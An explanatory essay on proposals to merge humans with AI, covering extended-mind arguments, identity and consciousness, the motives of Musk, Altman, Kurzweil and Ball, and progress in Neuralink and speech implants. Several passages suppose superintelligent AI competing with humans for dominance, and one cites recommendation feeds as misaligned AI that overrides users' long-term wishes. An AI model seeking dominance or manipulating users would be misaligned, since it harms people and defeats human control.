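# Merging humans with AI: the proposals, and whether what results would still be human

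## What does it mean to merge with AI?

Merging with AI means joining human minds with artificial intelligence. People use the phrase for anything from relying on a chatbot all day to having one's brain scanned and one's mind run on a computer, if it is still the same person's mind. In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman, then a leader of the AI company OpenAI, counted both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot as possible forms.

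Much of the interest comes from the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers traces the argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones. Several well-known technologists hope that merging would let people keep up. The philosopher Susan Schneider, who doubts the idea, reports two fears behind it in *The Future of the Mind* (2019): that hostile superintelligent AI will defeat us, and that AI will take our jobs. The more familiar response to the first fear is alignment, which means changing the AI, rather than the person, so that it pursues what its makers or humanity want.

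### Five forms of merger

Daily reliance on AI tools is the shallowest form of merging with AI. The tool stays outside the body and provides memory, calculation, drafting and advice on demand, though the person may get less practice at doing these things unaided. *Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on repetitive AI-assisted information seeking, distinguishes augmentation, which extends what people can do while preserving or building their own capacity, from substitution, in which the tool takes over a mental operation and the user's ability to perform it decays. The same chatbot can presumably do either, depending on how someone uses it.

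A brain-computer interface (BCI) that only reads the brain picks up neural signals, and software turns them into an output, such as a moving cursor or a word on a screen. This lets the person act without using their muscles. The device carries information out of the brain but puts nothing new into the mind, and the main loss is privacy. In an extract from her book *Artificial You*, Schneider observes that phone apps already collect people's locations and searches through settings too opaque to check, and she worries about what companies would do with innermost thoughts encoded on a chip.

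A BCI that also writes to the brain stimulates neurons, and so can cause a sensation or, in more ambitious schemes, supply a skill. Schneider imagines a shop in 2045 whose menu includes "Human Calculator", a chip for savant-level arithmetic, and "Hive Mind", which lets the wearer experience the innermost thoughts of loved ones. These would be large gains, but the wearer may no longer be sure that a thought began in his or her own head. A suggestion on a phone visibly comes from outside and the reader can ignore it, but a signal written into the brain may carry no sign of its origin.

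Gradual replacement goes further because it removes pieces of a living brain and puts artificial parts in their place, a few at a time, while the person stays awake. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes a version in which a tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to simulate that neuron's behaviour and connections, takes its place, and moves on to the next, until no original neuron is left. Chalmers calls this "gradual uploading", since the processing might move to an outside computer by radio. If every new part copies the old one exactly, the procedure adds nothing at first, but engineers could later speed up or extend the artificial parts in ways that living tissue would not allow. The person loses the biological brain along the way, though it is hard to say when. Schneider describes a more ordinary version, in which someone gets a chip for working memory, years later another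 that connects the brain to the internet, and then more. She asks at what point the owner would stop being the same person.

The last form is uploading, or whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a working model of it on a computer. In the method that Chalmers takes as his example, technicians freeze the brain, analyse it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the result into a simulation. This destroys the original brain. The simulation would be a mind, or something that behaves like one, and could in principle run faster than a brain and exist in several copies. A scan that left the brain alive would have to record the activity of neurons and synapses in fine detail from outside, and Chalmers saw no technology on the horizon that could do so. It would also be a strange sort of merger, because a second being would start up in the computer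 while the person scanned lost nothing and, as far as one can tell, gained nothing.

"Merger" accurately describes only some of these proposals. The word suggests that both partners remain, which is true of AI tools and brain-computer interfaces. By the end of gradual replacement, the biological partner is gone, and after uploading it is either dead or separate from the upload.

### The extended mind, and whether merging has already begun

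At the other end of the range, Altman wrote that the merge "has already started". His evidence was that phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines decide what they think. Many people would hesitate here too, and say that using a phone isn't a merger. The writer Émile Torres (2026) agrees with Altman that the merge has begun, but in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* presents this as a warning that the public is growing used to the push to digitise everything, including humanity.

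The best philosophical support for the claim predates both essays. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that a person's thinking, and even their beliefs, can lie partly outside the skull. A footnote explains that their names are listed in order of "degree of belief in the central thesis", so the philosopher Andy Clark was more convinced of it than Chalmers.

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players therefore use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit, instead of working it out in their heads. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They think the implant's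 work would plainly count as part of the player's thinking. But the button does the same computational job, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside the head. Excluding it for that reason would assume the answer. They conclude that if we would call a process cognitive when it happens in the head, we should also call it cognitive when it happens outside.

The notebook example extends this from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. We would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address, because the information was in her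 memory, ready for use. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed it too, before he opened the notebook, and for the same reason. They add a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and so walks to the wrong place. The two men have different beliefs, and nothing inside their heads accounts for the difference.

The obvious objections are that Otto could lose the notebook and that reading it is slow. Clark and Chalmers answer that drink or surgery can interfere with Inga's memory, and that someone whose biological memory had a slow connection to the rest of her brain would still have beliefs. But they don't count every object a person consults as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant, can easily get at the information, and automatically accepts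 what he finds. He also consciously endorsed each entry in the past, although they are less sure that this is necessary.

Clark and Chalmers expected the internet of 1998 to fail several of these conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Smartphones have since met the availability condition. Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* treats writing essays on laptops and navigating by phone as plausible cases of extended minds, and the implants of Elon Musk's company Neuralink as the most impressive case so far.

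Automatic acceptance is much harder to satisfy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that users should check a language model's output, so a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". I think this objection is right about the 1998 conditions, and it has the uncomfortable consequence that a credulous user, who believes whatever the chatbot replies, is closer to Otto than a careful one. The condition about past endorsement is also a problem, because much of what a chatbot produces is new to the person who asked, whereas Otto wrote his own entries.

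Neither point is decisive if one relaxes the conditions, as later writers have. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a "second wave" of extended mind theorists who hold that a tool can be part of the thinking process by complementing the brain, without doing the same job as a part of it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* itself prefers the notion of "AI extenders", which Hernández-Orallo and Vold proposed in 2019 and which does not require automatic acceptance. Unlike a notebook, an AI extender adapts to its user and has abilities of its own. This brings particular risks: the user's own ability may decline, the user may become dependent, and someone may manipulate the user through the tool. Clark maintains in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that building hybrid thinking systems is basic human nature. By a standard that broad, merging has certainly begun, but it began with language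 and with pen and paper, and AI is only the latest example.

Altman's own examples fit the extended mind thesis badly. Otto uses his notebook for his own purposes, but the feeds Altman describes are built to meet goals their makers set, and he admits he finds them very hard to resist. They look more like an outside influence on his mind than a part of it.

The thesis is also less reassuring about the deeper forms of merger than it might seem. Clark and Chalmers thought it "far from plausible" that consciousness spreads outside the head in their cases. Clark later held that the organism, and the brain within it, remains the core of the extended system, a position that *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes to challenge. A living brain surrounded by tools is different from tools with no brain among them. Still, the argument shares something with the case for uploading, because it holds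 that what makes something a belief is the role it plays, wherever it is. Someone who accepts that may find it natural to add that the material does not matter either.

### Three questions in one

People who ask whether merging would preserve humanity may be asking whether the same person survives, whether the result is conscious, or whether humankind continues.

Survival is a matter of numerical identity, which means being one and the same individual, not just an exactly similar one. When we say that an illness or a conversion made somebody "a different person", we assume that she still exists and has changed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains, so we aren't using "different" in the numerical sense.

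Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be a particular creature. Schneider's examples are seeing the colours of a sunset and smelling the morning's coffee. Whether a machine could have such experience depends partly on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system is organised and works, not on what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates the view with pain. Pain might be defined as whatever state bodily injury tends to cause and which tends to produce distress, a wish to be rid of it, and wincing or moaning. In humans, a certain kind of nerve activity might play that role. If a silicon state played it in a Martian or an android, that being would be in pain too. Opponents reply that consciousness needs living tissue, or some property of it that a digital computer lacks.

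An upload could be conscious and still not be the person who was uploaded. Chalmers imagines a perfect twin, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate with the same conscious states as the original. If someone kills the original and spares the twin, the original is still dead.

Survival also does not guarantee consciousness. Some philosophers hold that each of us is a biological organism and survives as long as that organism does. If they are right, a patient in an irreversible vegetative state who has no mental life still exists. Those who tie survival to memory and other psychological links would say that the patient no longer exists. Schneider warns that if AI cannot be conscious, a chip that replaced the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness would leave a "zombie", which behaves like its former self but feels nothing. On the organism view, you might well still exist as that zombie.

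Suppose that everyone alive goes through gradual replacement, that each of them survives it and stays conscious, and that no more biological children are born. Within a generation there would be no living human organisms, even though nobody had died. Would humankind have continued? Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, notes that "human extinction" has several meanings, which can lead to conflicting conclusions about which future would be best. Terminal extinction is the end of our species, whether or not it leaves successors, while final extinction is the end of our species with no successors left. If belonging to the species requires a living human body, humankind in this scenario has undergone terminal but not final extinction, even though everyone survived. Conversely, a volunteer may die in a failed upload while humankind continues.

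## Who proposes merging with AI, and why?

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, made the earliest well-known proposal for joining human minds with computers. Licklider wanted a machine he could think with as he would with a colleague, and his proposal had nothing to do with protecting people from computers. At the time, someone with a problem might spend a day with a programmer and then wait until the following week for a few minutes of computer time. In 1957 Licklider recorded his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted from them. A computer could do the clerical work, while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the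 results.

He took the word "symbiosis" from biology. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other completely but remain two organisms. Working through a problem with a chatbot today is close to what he described.

Licklider was willing to concede that machines would one day dominate thinking, and he saw symbiosis between people and computers as an interim arrangement. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much military problem solving alone until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, although Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Some people now propose merging as a way to stop machines from overtaking us, but Licklider never promised that symbiosis would do that.

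In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that robots would surpass human beings and take their place. He welcomed this because he thought of the robots as humanity's children. People who wanted to go with them would be able to have a robot surgeon turn their brains into a computer program, layer by layer, while they stayed awake. Uploading thus entered the discussion as a way to join our successors rather than control them.

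The inventor Ray Kurzweil helped to popularise the term "singularity", meaning the point at which machine intelligence overtakes ours and progress becomes impossible to predict. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), as summarised by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, he forecast that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045. Kurzweil described the merger as the fifth of six epochs in the history of the universe, after physics and chemistry, life, brains, and technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through the cosmos. His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* (2024), keeps both dates. He expects that in the 2030s microscopic robots in the brain will connect it to computers elsewhere.

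### Musk and the boot loader

Elon Musk came to the idea through fear of AI. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this looked increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that loads the operating system when a computer starts up and is not needed after that.

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, after a quarrel with Google's Larry Page about whether to favour humans over digital life. A year later he founded Neuralink to build brain-computer interfaces, as the journalist Ashlee Vance recounts in a cover story for *LIFE*. Musk had first tried to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, but "This was futile," he said, as quoted in Fortune (2023). An implant would upgrade the brain so that our species could still compete. On this account, merging was a fallback that Musk might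 have had less use for if governments had listened.

He gave a similar reason under oath in April 2026, while suing OpenAI for betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit. He told the jury that Neuralink's goal was "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis", according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Neuralink's website instead markets the implant as a way to restore autonomy to people with unmet medical needs, as the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against ‘Terminator outcome’ in OpenAI testimony* (2026) notes. Musk also made the medical case to the jury, saying that the technology had let people with quadriplegia and the neurodegenerative disease ALS use computers and phones, and speak again (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

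Musk had been giving this explanation for years before the trial, where he had an obvious reason to stress his concern for safety because he was accusing others of abandoning a safety mission. The medical purpose doesn't contradict his explanation. Experimental brain surgery is much easier to justify for a paralysed patient than for a healthy person who wants to keep up with AI, so a company with Musk's ambition would probably start with patients.

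The benefit he promises has changed. He argued earlier that implants would make people capable enough to compete with AI. In court he said that symbiosis could give us "an AI that is better for humanity". This further claim needs its own argument, because raising people's abilities would not by itself change how an AI behaves.

### What Altman argued in "The Merge"

In a 2016 interview with *The New Yorker*, before he wrote his essay, Altman said that a future without a merge would bring conflict, in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". He also said that we need to "level up humans", because our descendants will either conquer the galaxy or extinguish consciousness forever. He called uploading the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile article, quotes these remarks as evidence that Altman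 wants our species to disappear. The remarks contain two different reasons for merging. One is to avoid conflict with AI, and the other is the appeal of what people might become.

Altman posted "The Merge" on his blog on 7 December 2017. He reported that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess the year in which humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. He thought they had stopped calling the merge "the singularity" partly because it now felt uncomfortably real, and perhaps also because the word suggests a single moment, while he expected a gradual process, which is harder to notice.

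This is why Altman could claim that the merge had already begun. He pointed to the hold that phones and feeds have over people, and to what he called "co-evolution", in which AI systems change how people behave, people improve the systems, and the systems help design better chips for the next generation of AI. He also said that no single person understands the algorithms any longer. All of this may be true without anything having merged, just as dogs and people have shaped each other for thousands of years and are still two species.

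The forms of merging Altman allowed vary widely, from electrodes in the brain to friendship with a chatbot. His essay does not mention uploading. Truthdig argues that friendship with an AI isn't a true merge, and that humans would have to become digital to form "one team" with a superintelligence, since it cannot become a biological human. This reads too much into the essay. The interview shows that uploading attracted Altman, but he wrote in the essay that people still had to figure out what a successful merge would look like.

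He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that superhuman AI is coming unless we destroy ourselves first, and that two species will come into conflict when both want something only one can have. Humans and AI would both want to be the dominant species, "on the planet and beyond". The way to avoid the conflict, he argued, is for both to belong to one team whose members care about each other's well-being. Otherwise, he guessed, we will be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a branch of the evolutionary tree. Musk had used the bootloader metaphor three years earlier.

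Altman called merging the "best case" after comparing it with only two other futures, conflict and fading away. He left out a superhuman AI that has no wish to dominate anyone, which is what alignment researchers are trying to produce. If they succeeded, there would be no contest for dominance, and this reason for merging would no longer apply. Altman also hoped that humans and AI would be on the same team, but he didn't explain how electrodes or friendship would make an AI care about the team's human members.

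### Nectome, and what Altman has said since

Three months after the essay, *Nectome Wants to Preserve Your Brain for Decades* (Donnelly, 2018) reported that Altman was one of 25 people who had paid $10,000 to a start-up called Nectome. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," Altman said. The company planned to connect terminally ill customers to life support, anaesthetise them, and pump embalming chemicals through the arteries in their necks while they were still alive. Its founders described the process as "100% fatal". They hoped it would preserve the brain in enough detail for someone to upload its contents in the future, perhaps centuries later.

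Altman had not committed himself to much. The money was a refundable deposit for a place on a waiting list, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation*. The service was not on sale in April 2018, when the MIT Media Lab ended its contract with Nectome, as Korosec (2018) reported in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*. Altman was also president of Y Combinator, the investment firm backing Nectome, so the deposit may have been partly a show of support. Still, it points to a motive missing from the essay. Nectome's customers hoped to avoid death, and storing their brains would do nothing to prevent a conflict with AI in the meantime.

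By June 2025 the merge had become a much smaller part of Altman's public thinking. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly" and imagined high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces as a breakthrough that might come by 2035. He thought many people would go on living much as before, while "at least some people will probably decide to 'plug in'". This fits poorly with the 2017 argument, because if the purpose of merging is to put humans and AI on one team, it matters a great deal that many humans won't merge.

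His 2025 plan for safety was to solve the alignment problem, then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in the hands of any one person, company or country. Neither step involved a merge. In 2017 he had cited social media feeds as evidence that the merge had started, but in 2025 he used them as an example of misaligned AI, because they exploit something in the brain that overrides what people want in the long term. If he was right in 2025, the merging he saw in 2017 was partly a case of misalignment, the problem he now wants to solve first.

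In May 2026 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate" people, not "entities to replace them". The post was about employment, as Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* makes clear, and Altman went on to predict that people will find new and more fulfilling work. The post need not mean he has changed his mind about merging, since a brain implant would also augment its user.

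A month later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist published a plan for the company, *Built for broad benefit*, that does not mention merging (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that a key role for people in the long term will be "deciding what is worth doing". Licklider proposed a very similar division of labour in 1960, but he gave people the job of setting goals only "in the early years".

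It is hard to tell how much of this reflects a change of mind. In *AI's big messaging pivot*, on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith thinks Altman's message on jobs has evolved over several years, but he also sees good commercial reasons for the change. Polls show Americans turning against AI, politicians are discussing controls, and OpenAI can present itself as friendlier to workers than its rival Anthropic. Smith suspects that many people in the industry still privately expect AI to make humans obsolete, though repeating the new message may lead some of them to believe it.

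Altman most likely still finds merging attractive but no longer relies on it, at least in public, as the main protection against AI. In another *New Yorker* interview, published in 2026 and quoted by Truthdig, he defined winning as a future in which people "crazy uplevel" and the "insane sci-fi future" comes true for everyone. He has also co-founded a brain-interface company, Merge Labs.

In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that we are now in the singularity, and Musk wrote the same on X, nineteen years before the date Kurzweil predicted. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an industry analyst, Brian Jackson, who disagrees, saying that AI does not yet set its own goals or sustain itself. Altman and Musk were talking about progress in machines, but Kurzweil had predicted that humans would be merging with machines by the time of the singularity. If AI arrives before people can merge with it, that is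 a problem for anyone who wants to merge as a defence.

### Dean Ball's case for keeping up

Dean Ball, a writer on technology policy who later advised the White House on AI, defends merging because he thinks augmenting our brains is probably the only way to keep up with AI, even if no AI ever tries to harm us. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2024, he expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant with expertise in every technical field. Soon afterwards, each person will have the equivalent of a ten-person company, then one of a hundred, then a thousand. All these systems will work for people and deal with one another in ways we may not understand in detail. Ball's main question is how people could still understand such a world.

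Ball thinks closer links with AI could change what the mind can do, as the invention of writing did. Before people could write, they could not look back at their earlier thoughts, so they could not have followed a long chain of reasoning. Most of his examples need no surgery. Earphones already filter what their wearers hear, and he imagines later versions that also pick up electrical activity through the scalp. The signals are crude, but AI is good at extracting information from such signals. A system with enough access to someone's brain data might be better than that person at expressing what they want to write. The AI might also benefit by drawing on the practical knowledge that people have but cannot put into words.

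Ball admits he has no idea whether any of these devices would let us keep pace, and allows that a better user interface might be all we need. He hopes that people will be able to refuse, but worries that they won't. His comparison with writing may support his case less than he wants. Writing stays the same while people learn to use it, but AI systems will go on improving, so a device that doubled someone's speed of thought would help them keep up only until the systems had doubled theirs.

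### Safety and destiny

Proof that superintelligent AI would never harm us would affect these motives differently. Musk's stated reason for merging would largely disappear, though his patients would still want their implants. Kurzweil would still favor merging, since he sees it as the next stage in the growth of intelligence. Ball would still worry about keeping up. Altman's argument in "The Merge" would no longer apply, but he would still have the enthusiasm he showed in his 2016 interview.

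The two motives also lead to different forms of merger. Someone merging for safety should choose the least invasive form that provides it, because each further step puts more of that person at risk. If a headset is enough, there is no reason to have surgery. But someone who sees merging as the next step in evolution has little reason to stop while any of the biological brain is left. The motive therefore matters when a company or its founder asks the public to accept an implant.

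A safety proposal can also fail in ways that everyone recognises. It fails if the implants arrive too late, or if alignment does the job at less cost. The destiny argument is harder to test because its supporters seldom write it out. Assembled from the statements of Altman, Kurzweil and Ball, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If the laws of physics allow a technology, people will eventually develop it.
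2. The laws of physics allow superhuman AI and devices that join it to human minds.
3. So people will eventually merge with AI.
4. Merging continues the process that produced us, through biological evolution and then through tools such as writing.
5. Whatever continues that process is good.
6. So merging with AI is good, and we should welcome it.

Altman states the first premise almost word for word. The fourth comes from Kurzweil's epochs and, in a more cautious form, from Ball. None of the three states the fifth so bluntly, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it or something like it.

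The first premise is doubtful. Scientists have been able to clone mammals since the 1990s, yet nobody is known to have cloned a human. A defender can reply that somebody eventually will, but a delay of a century would make a great difference to anyone alive today. Smith observes that most people see progress in AI as a choice society makes, not as inevitable, so when an AI company warns them of what is coming, they hear a threat.

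Altman's proposals suggest that he partly agrees with them. In the essay where he wrote that the process "probably cannot be stopped", he also called for worldwide coordination, and in 2026 he and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary. Ball would reply that strict limits on software require governments to use surveillance and force worldwide. That is a serious objection to such limits, but it doesn't show that the technology is inevitable.

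Even if people develop the technology, the third step follows only if they also use it. Altman now expects many to choose not to.

Even if merging is inevitable, that doesn't make it good. The sun will eventually make the earth uninhabitable, and nobody thinks we should welcome that. Kurzweil and Altman don't accept their own deaths as good just because death seems inevitable. Every human being so far has died or is expected to, yet Kurzweil has spent decades trying to live long enough to escape death, and Altman put down $10,000 for a chance to escape it.

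The appeal to evolution can't fill this gap. Evolution produced human intelligence, but it also produced parasites and drove most of the species that ever lived to extinction. If humans served as the boot loader for digital intelligence and then died out, that would continue the process just as well as a merge would. Altman's essay presents these as the two possible futures, but he hopes only for the merge, so his preference must come from something other than evolution.

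A supporter could instead argue, as Kurzweil also does, that merging is good because it would cure diseases, lengthen lives and make people more intelligent. These are equally good reasons to merge whether or not merging is avoidable, so predicting that it is inevitable doesn't strengthen them. They also assume that the people who merge will still exist afterwards to enjoy the benefits.

The more modest reply is that superhuman AI is coming whether we like it or not, and merging is the least bad way to live with it. This is closer to what Altman wrote in 2017, and it avoids the mistake of treating a forecast as a recommendation. Only the AI is inevitable in this version, so the case for merging depends on whether merging would protect people better than the alternatives.

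## How far have brain implants and uploading come?

Brain implants can now turn a paralysed person's intentions into cursor movements, text and speech. They are much less able to send information into the brain. Nobody has yet made a complete and faithful emulation of any brain, even a worm's, and the forms of merger that would alter a healthy person's mind are still only plans.

### From a neuron to a cursor

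An accident at a lake in 2016 paralysed Noland Arbaugh from the neck down. For eight years he worked a computer by tapping its screen with a stick held in his mouth. On 28 January 2024 he became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. In his *LIFE* story, Vance describes how a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull and the company's robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. The threads carry 1,024 electrodes and hang from a device about the size of a coin, which sits in the skull and transmits wirelessly.

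Arbaugh's injury had cut the connection between his brain and his hands, but his motor cortex still became active when he tried to move them. When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes briefly, and a nearby electrode can detect the change. The implant counts these "spikes" on each electrode many times a second, producing a constantly changing list of numbers.

Nobody can tell from the list alone what the user wants. Engineers therefore ask the user to attempt a known movement, such as following a dot on the screen with one hand, and record the activity that goes with it. They use these recordings to train a decoder, a program that predicts the intended movement from the activity. In its simplest form a decoder is the equation

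v = Wx + b

where x is the list of firing rates, v is the velocity of the cursor, and training finds the values of W and b that predict best. If a neuron tends to fire more when the user tries to move right, it gets a positive weight for rightward movement. Modern decoders are often neural networks, but they learn from the same kind of examples. Once training is over, the software moves the cursor several times a second while the user watches and corrects it, much as one does with a mouse.

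Arbaugh's implant soon lost most of its contacts, because many threads slipped out of the brain tissue. Only 10 to 15 per cent of his electrodes were still working by the time Neuralink operated on a second patient, who had 39 per cent, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The company made up for much of the loss with better software. On the 133rd day after surgery, with about 15 per cent of his electrodes active, Arbaugh set a personal record of 9.51 bits per second, as the fan site ElonX reports in *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*

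Bits per second measure how quickly and accurately someone can pick a target. In the usual test, one square in a grid lights up and the user has to click on it. If the grid has N squares and the user makes C correct and I incorrect selections in t seconds, the score is

B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − I) / t

With 900 squares, a correct click is worth about 9.8 bits, so a score like Arbaugh's would mean roughly one correct click per second.

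In a 2017 Stanford study, the best of three patients using a brain implant to control a cursor reached 3.7 bits per second. Musk predicted in 2024 that Neuralink would beat the record "by orders of magnitude". Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), citing the company's own figures, reports that by January 2026 several Neuralink participants had passed 10 bits per second, compared with 8 to 10 for an able-bodied person using a mouse. Ten bits per second is a little under three times the Stanford result. This is a huge gain for people who cannot use a mouse, but it would give other people hardly any extra speed.

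Neuralink had three participants in early 2025, and they used the implant on their own for an average of 6.5 hours a day, according to The Debrief's *Neuralink's first human trials mark one year of control through telepathy*. It had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to begin a "pivotal" trial, which is meant to supply the main evidence for approval to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* points out that permission to run the trial is not approval of the implant. The company had not announced how many people would take part or for how long.

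### Turning brain activity into speech

Conversation is slow with a brain-controlled cursor. Speech implants record from the brain areas that control the lips, tongue and larynx while the user tries to talk. A decoder estimates which speech sounds the user is attempting, and a language model then picks the most likely words.

The same approach works for typing. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) describes two paralysed people who typed by attempting the finger movements they would use on an ordinary keyboard. According to the abstract, the decoder needed as few as 30 sentences of practice, and the result improved with a "5-gram" language model, which estimates how likely each word is from the four before it. The faster of the two reached 22 words per minute, with errors in 1.6 per cent of words. Brown University's *Brain computer interface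 enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) explains that both participants used the device where they lived, and that the researchers belong to BrainGate, a group of universities and hospitals that has tested implants for two decades.

The main results so far are:

| Team and year | What the user attempts | Words per minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | Speaking | 62 | 23.8% of words |
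| UC San Francisco, 2023 | Speaking | 78 | About 25% of words |
| BrainGate, 2026 | Typing | 22 | 1.6% of words |
| UC Davis and BrainGate, 2026 | Speaking | 56 | Under 1% in tests, 8% in daily life |
| Neuralink, 2026 | Speaking | 75 | 5.8% of words |

Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words per minute. Stanford and Neuralink both let the decoder choose from 125,000 words, so the drop in errors between them is impressive, even though the patients were different. But Neuralink's figures come from one person with ALS in the first week of use. As the Chinese commentator 老孙去也 objects in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026), the company has not published a full paper or made clear whether 75 words per minute was a peak or an average, or whether the participant was reading from a script. The trial, VOICE, aims to enrol about six people. Its main measure is harm from the device or the surgery over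 twelve months, and speech performance is a secondary measure, according to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026).

The UC Davis result is slower but seems to me the stronger evidence. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, averaging more than six hours a day, and produced over 180,000 sentences. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that he did so without researchers present and worked full time. The 99 per cent in the headline comes from controlled tests, and accuracy in everyday use was 92 per cent. A figure that a company announces from a single week may therefore overstate everyday performance.

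Other companies balance less invasive surgery against signal quality differently. The Texas company Paradromics puts 421 electrodes into the brain. In September 2026 it announced that its first speech participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had answered open-ended questions in her own words and talked to her grandchildren by phone. The company claims in *Think Fast* that its device exceeds 200 bits per second, more than 20 times Neuralink's first reported performance. That figure is from a benchmark of the device's transmission capacity, and no patient converses at near that rate. Synchron avoids opening the skull by passing a mesh with 16 electrodes through a vein into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, but the vessel wall blurs the signal, and users mostly make simple selections. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film with 1,024 electrodes on the brain's surface without piercing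 it.

### Giving orders to Grok

In autumn 2026 Neuralink showed a participant in its speech trial giving commands to Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company. The participant imagined saying "Hey Neuralink" and then a command, and Grok carried out the task on the computer, according to Губайловский's *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*. The participant also phoned his wife in a synthetic voice and typed in several apps without a keyboard. Users previously had to press a button to start and stop the decoder. The new version detects from neural activity when the person means to speak, which helps people who can't press a button.

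Neuralink presented this as an early example of people working with AI directly. It is the nearest thing so far to the merger Neuralink's founder talks about, but the chatbot had no more direct a connection to the participant's mind than to anyone else's. Grok received a short command in words, as it would have from a keyboard, and the participant saw and heard the result. Vance goes too far when he writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain". The AI most involved in these implants is the decoder, which infers what the user is trying to do.

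The demonstration offers little to a healthy person, who can speak to a phone about twice as fast as Neuralink's best reported speed, without surgery. The company hopes to reach 140 words per minute, but that would only roughly match speech, so healthy people would need some other reason to want an implant. Investment analysts at Contrary Research note that the company also plans to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once it has shown that the device is safe.

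### Why writing to the brain is harder

Doctors already use devices that send signals into the nervous system. Cochlear implants turn sound into electrical stimulation of the auditory nerve, and deep brain stimulators reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. In experiments, electrodes in the part of the cortex that processes touch have made paralysed people feel pressure on a particular finger.

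Vision is the next target. An electrode in the visual cortex typically makes the person see a spot of light, so a useful picture needs many spots in the right places. Musk has promised that Neuralink's vision implant, Blindsight, will give sight to people with total blindness, including those who never had any vision (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness*). People blind from birth are the hardest case, because their visual cortex has developed without any images to process. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists the human study as "upcoming" and describes an implant in a blind cat named Kaya.

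No existing device can write a complex thought into someone's brain. To give Otto, the man with the notebook, a memory of the museum's address, an engineer would have to know which connections between Otto's neurons would store "53rd Street", how strong to make each of them, and how to link them to everything else he knows about museums and New York. No one knows any of this, and the arrangement differs from person to person. An electrode also excites whatever cells are near it, so it couldn't adjust the right connections even if someone had a list of them.

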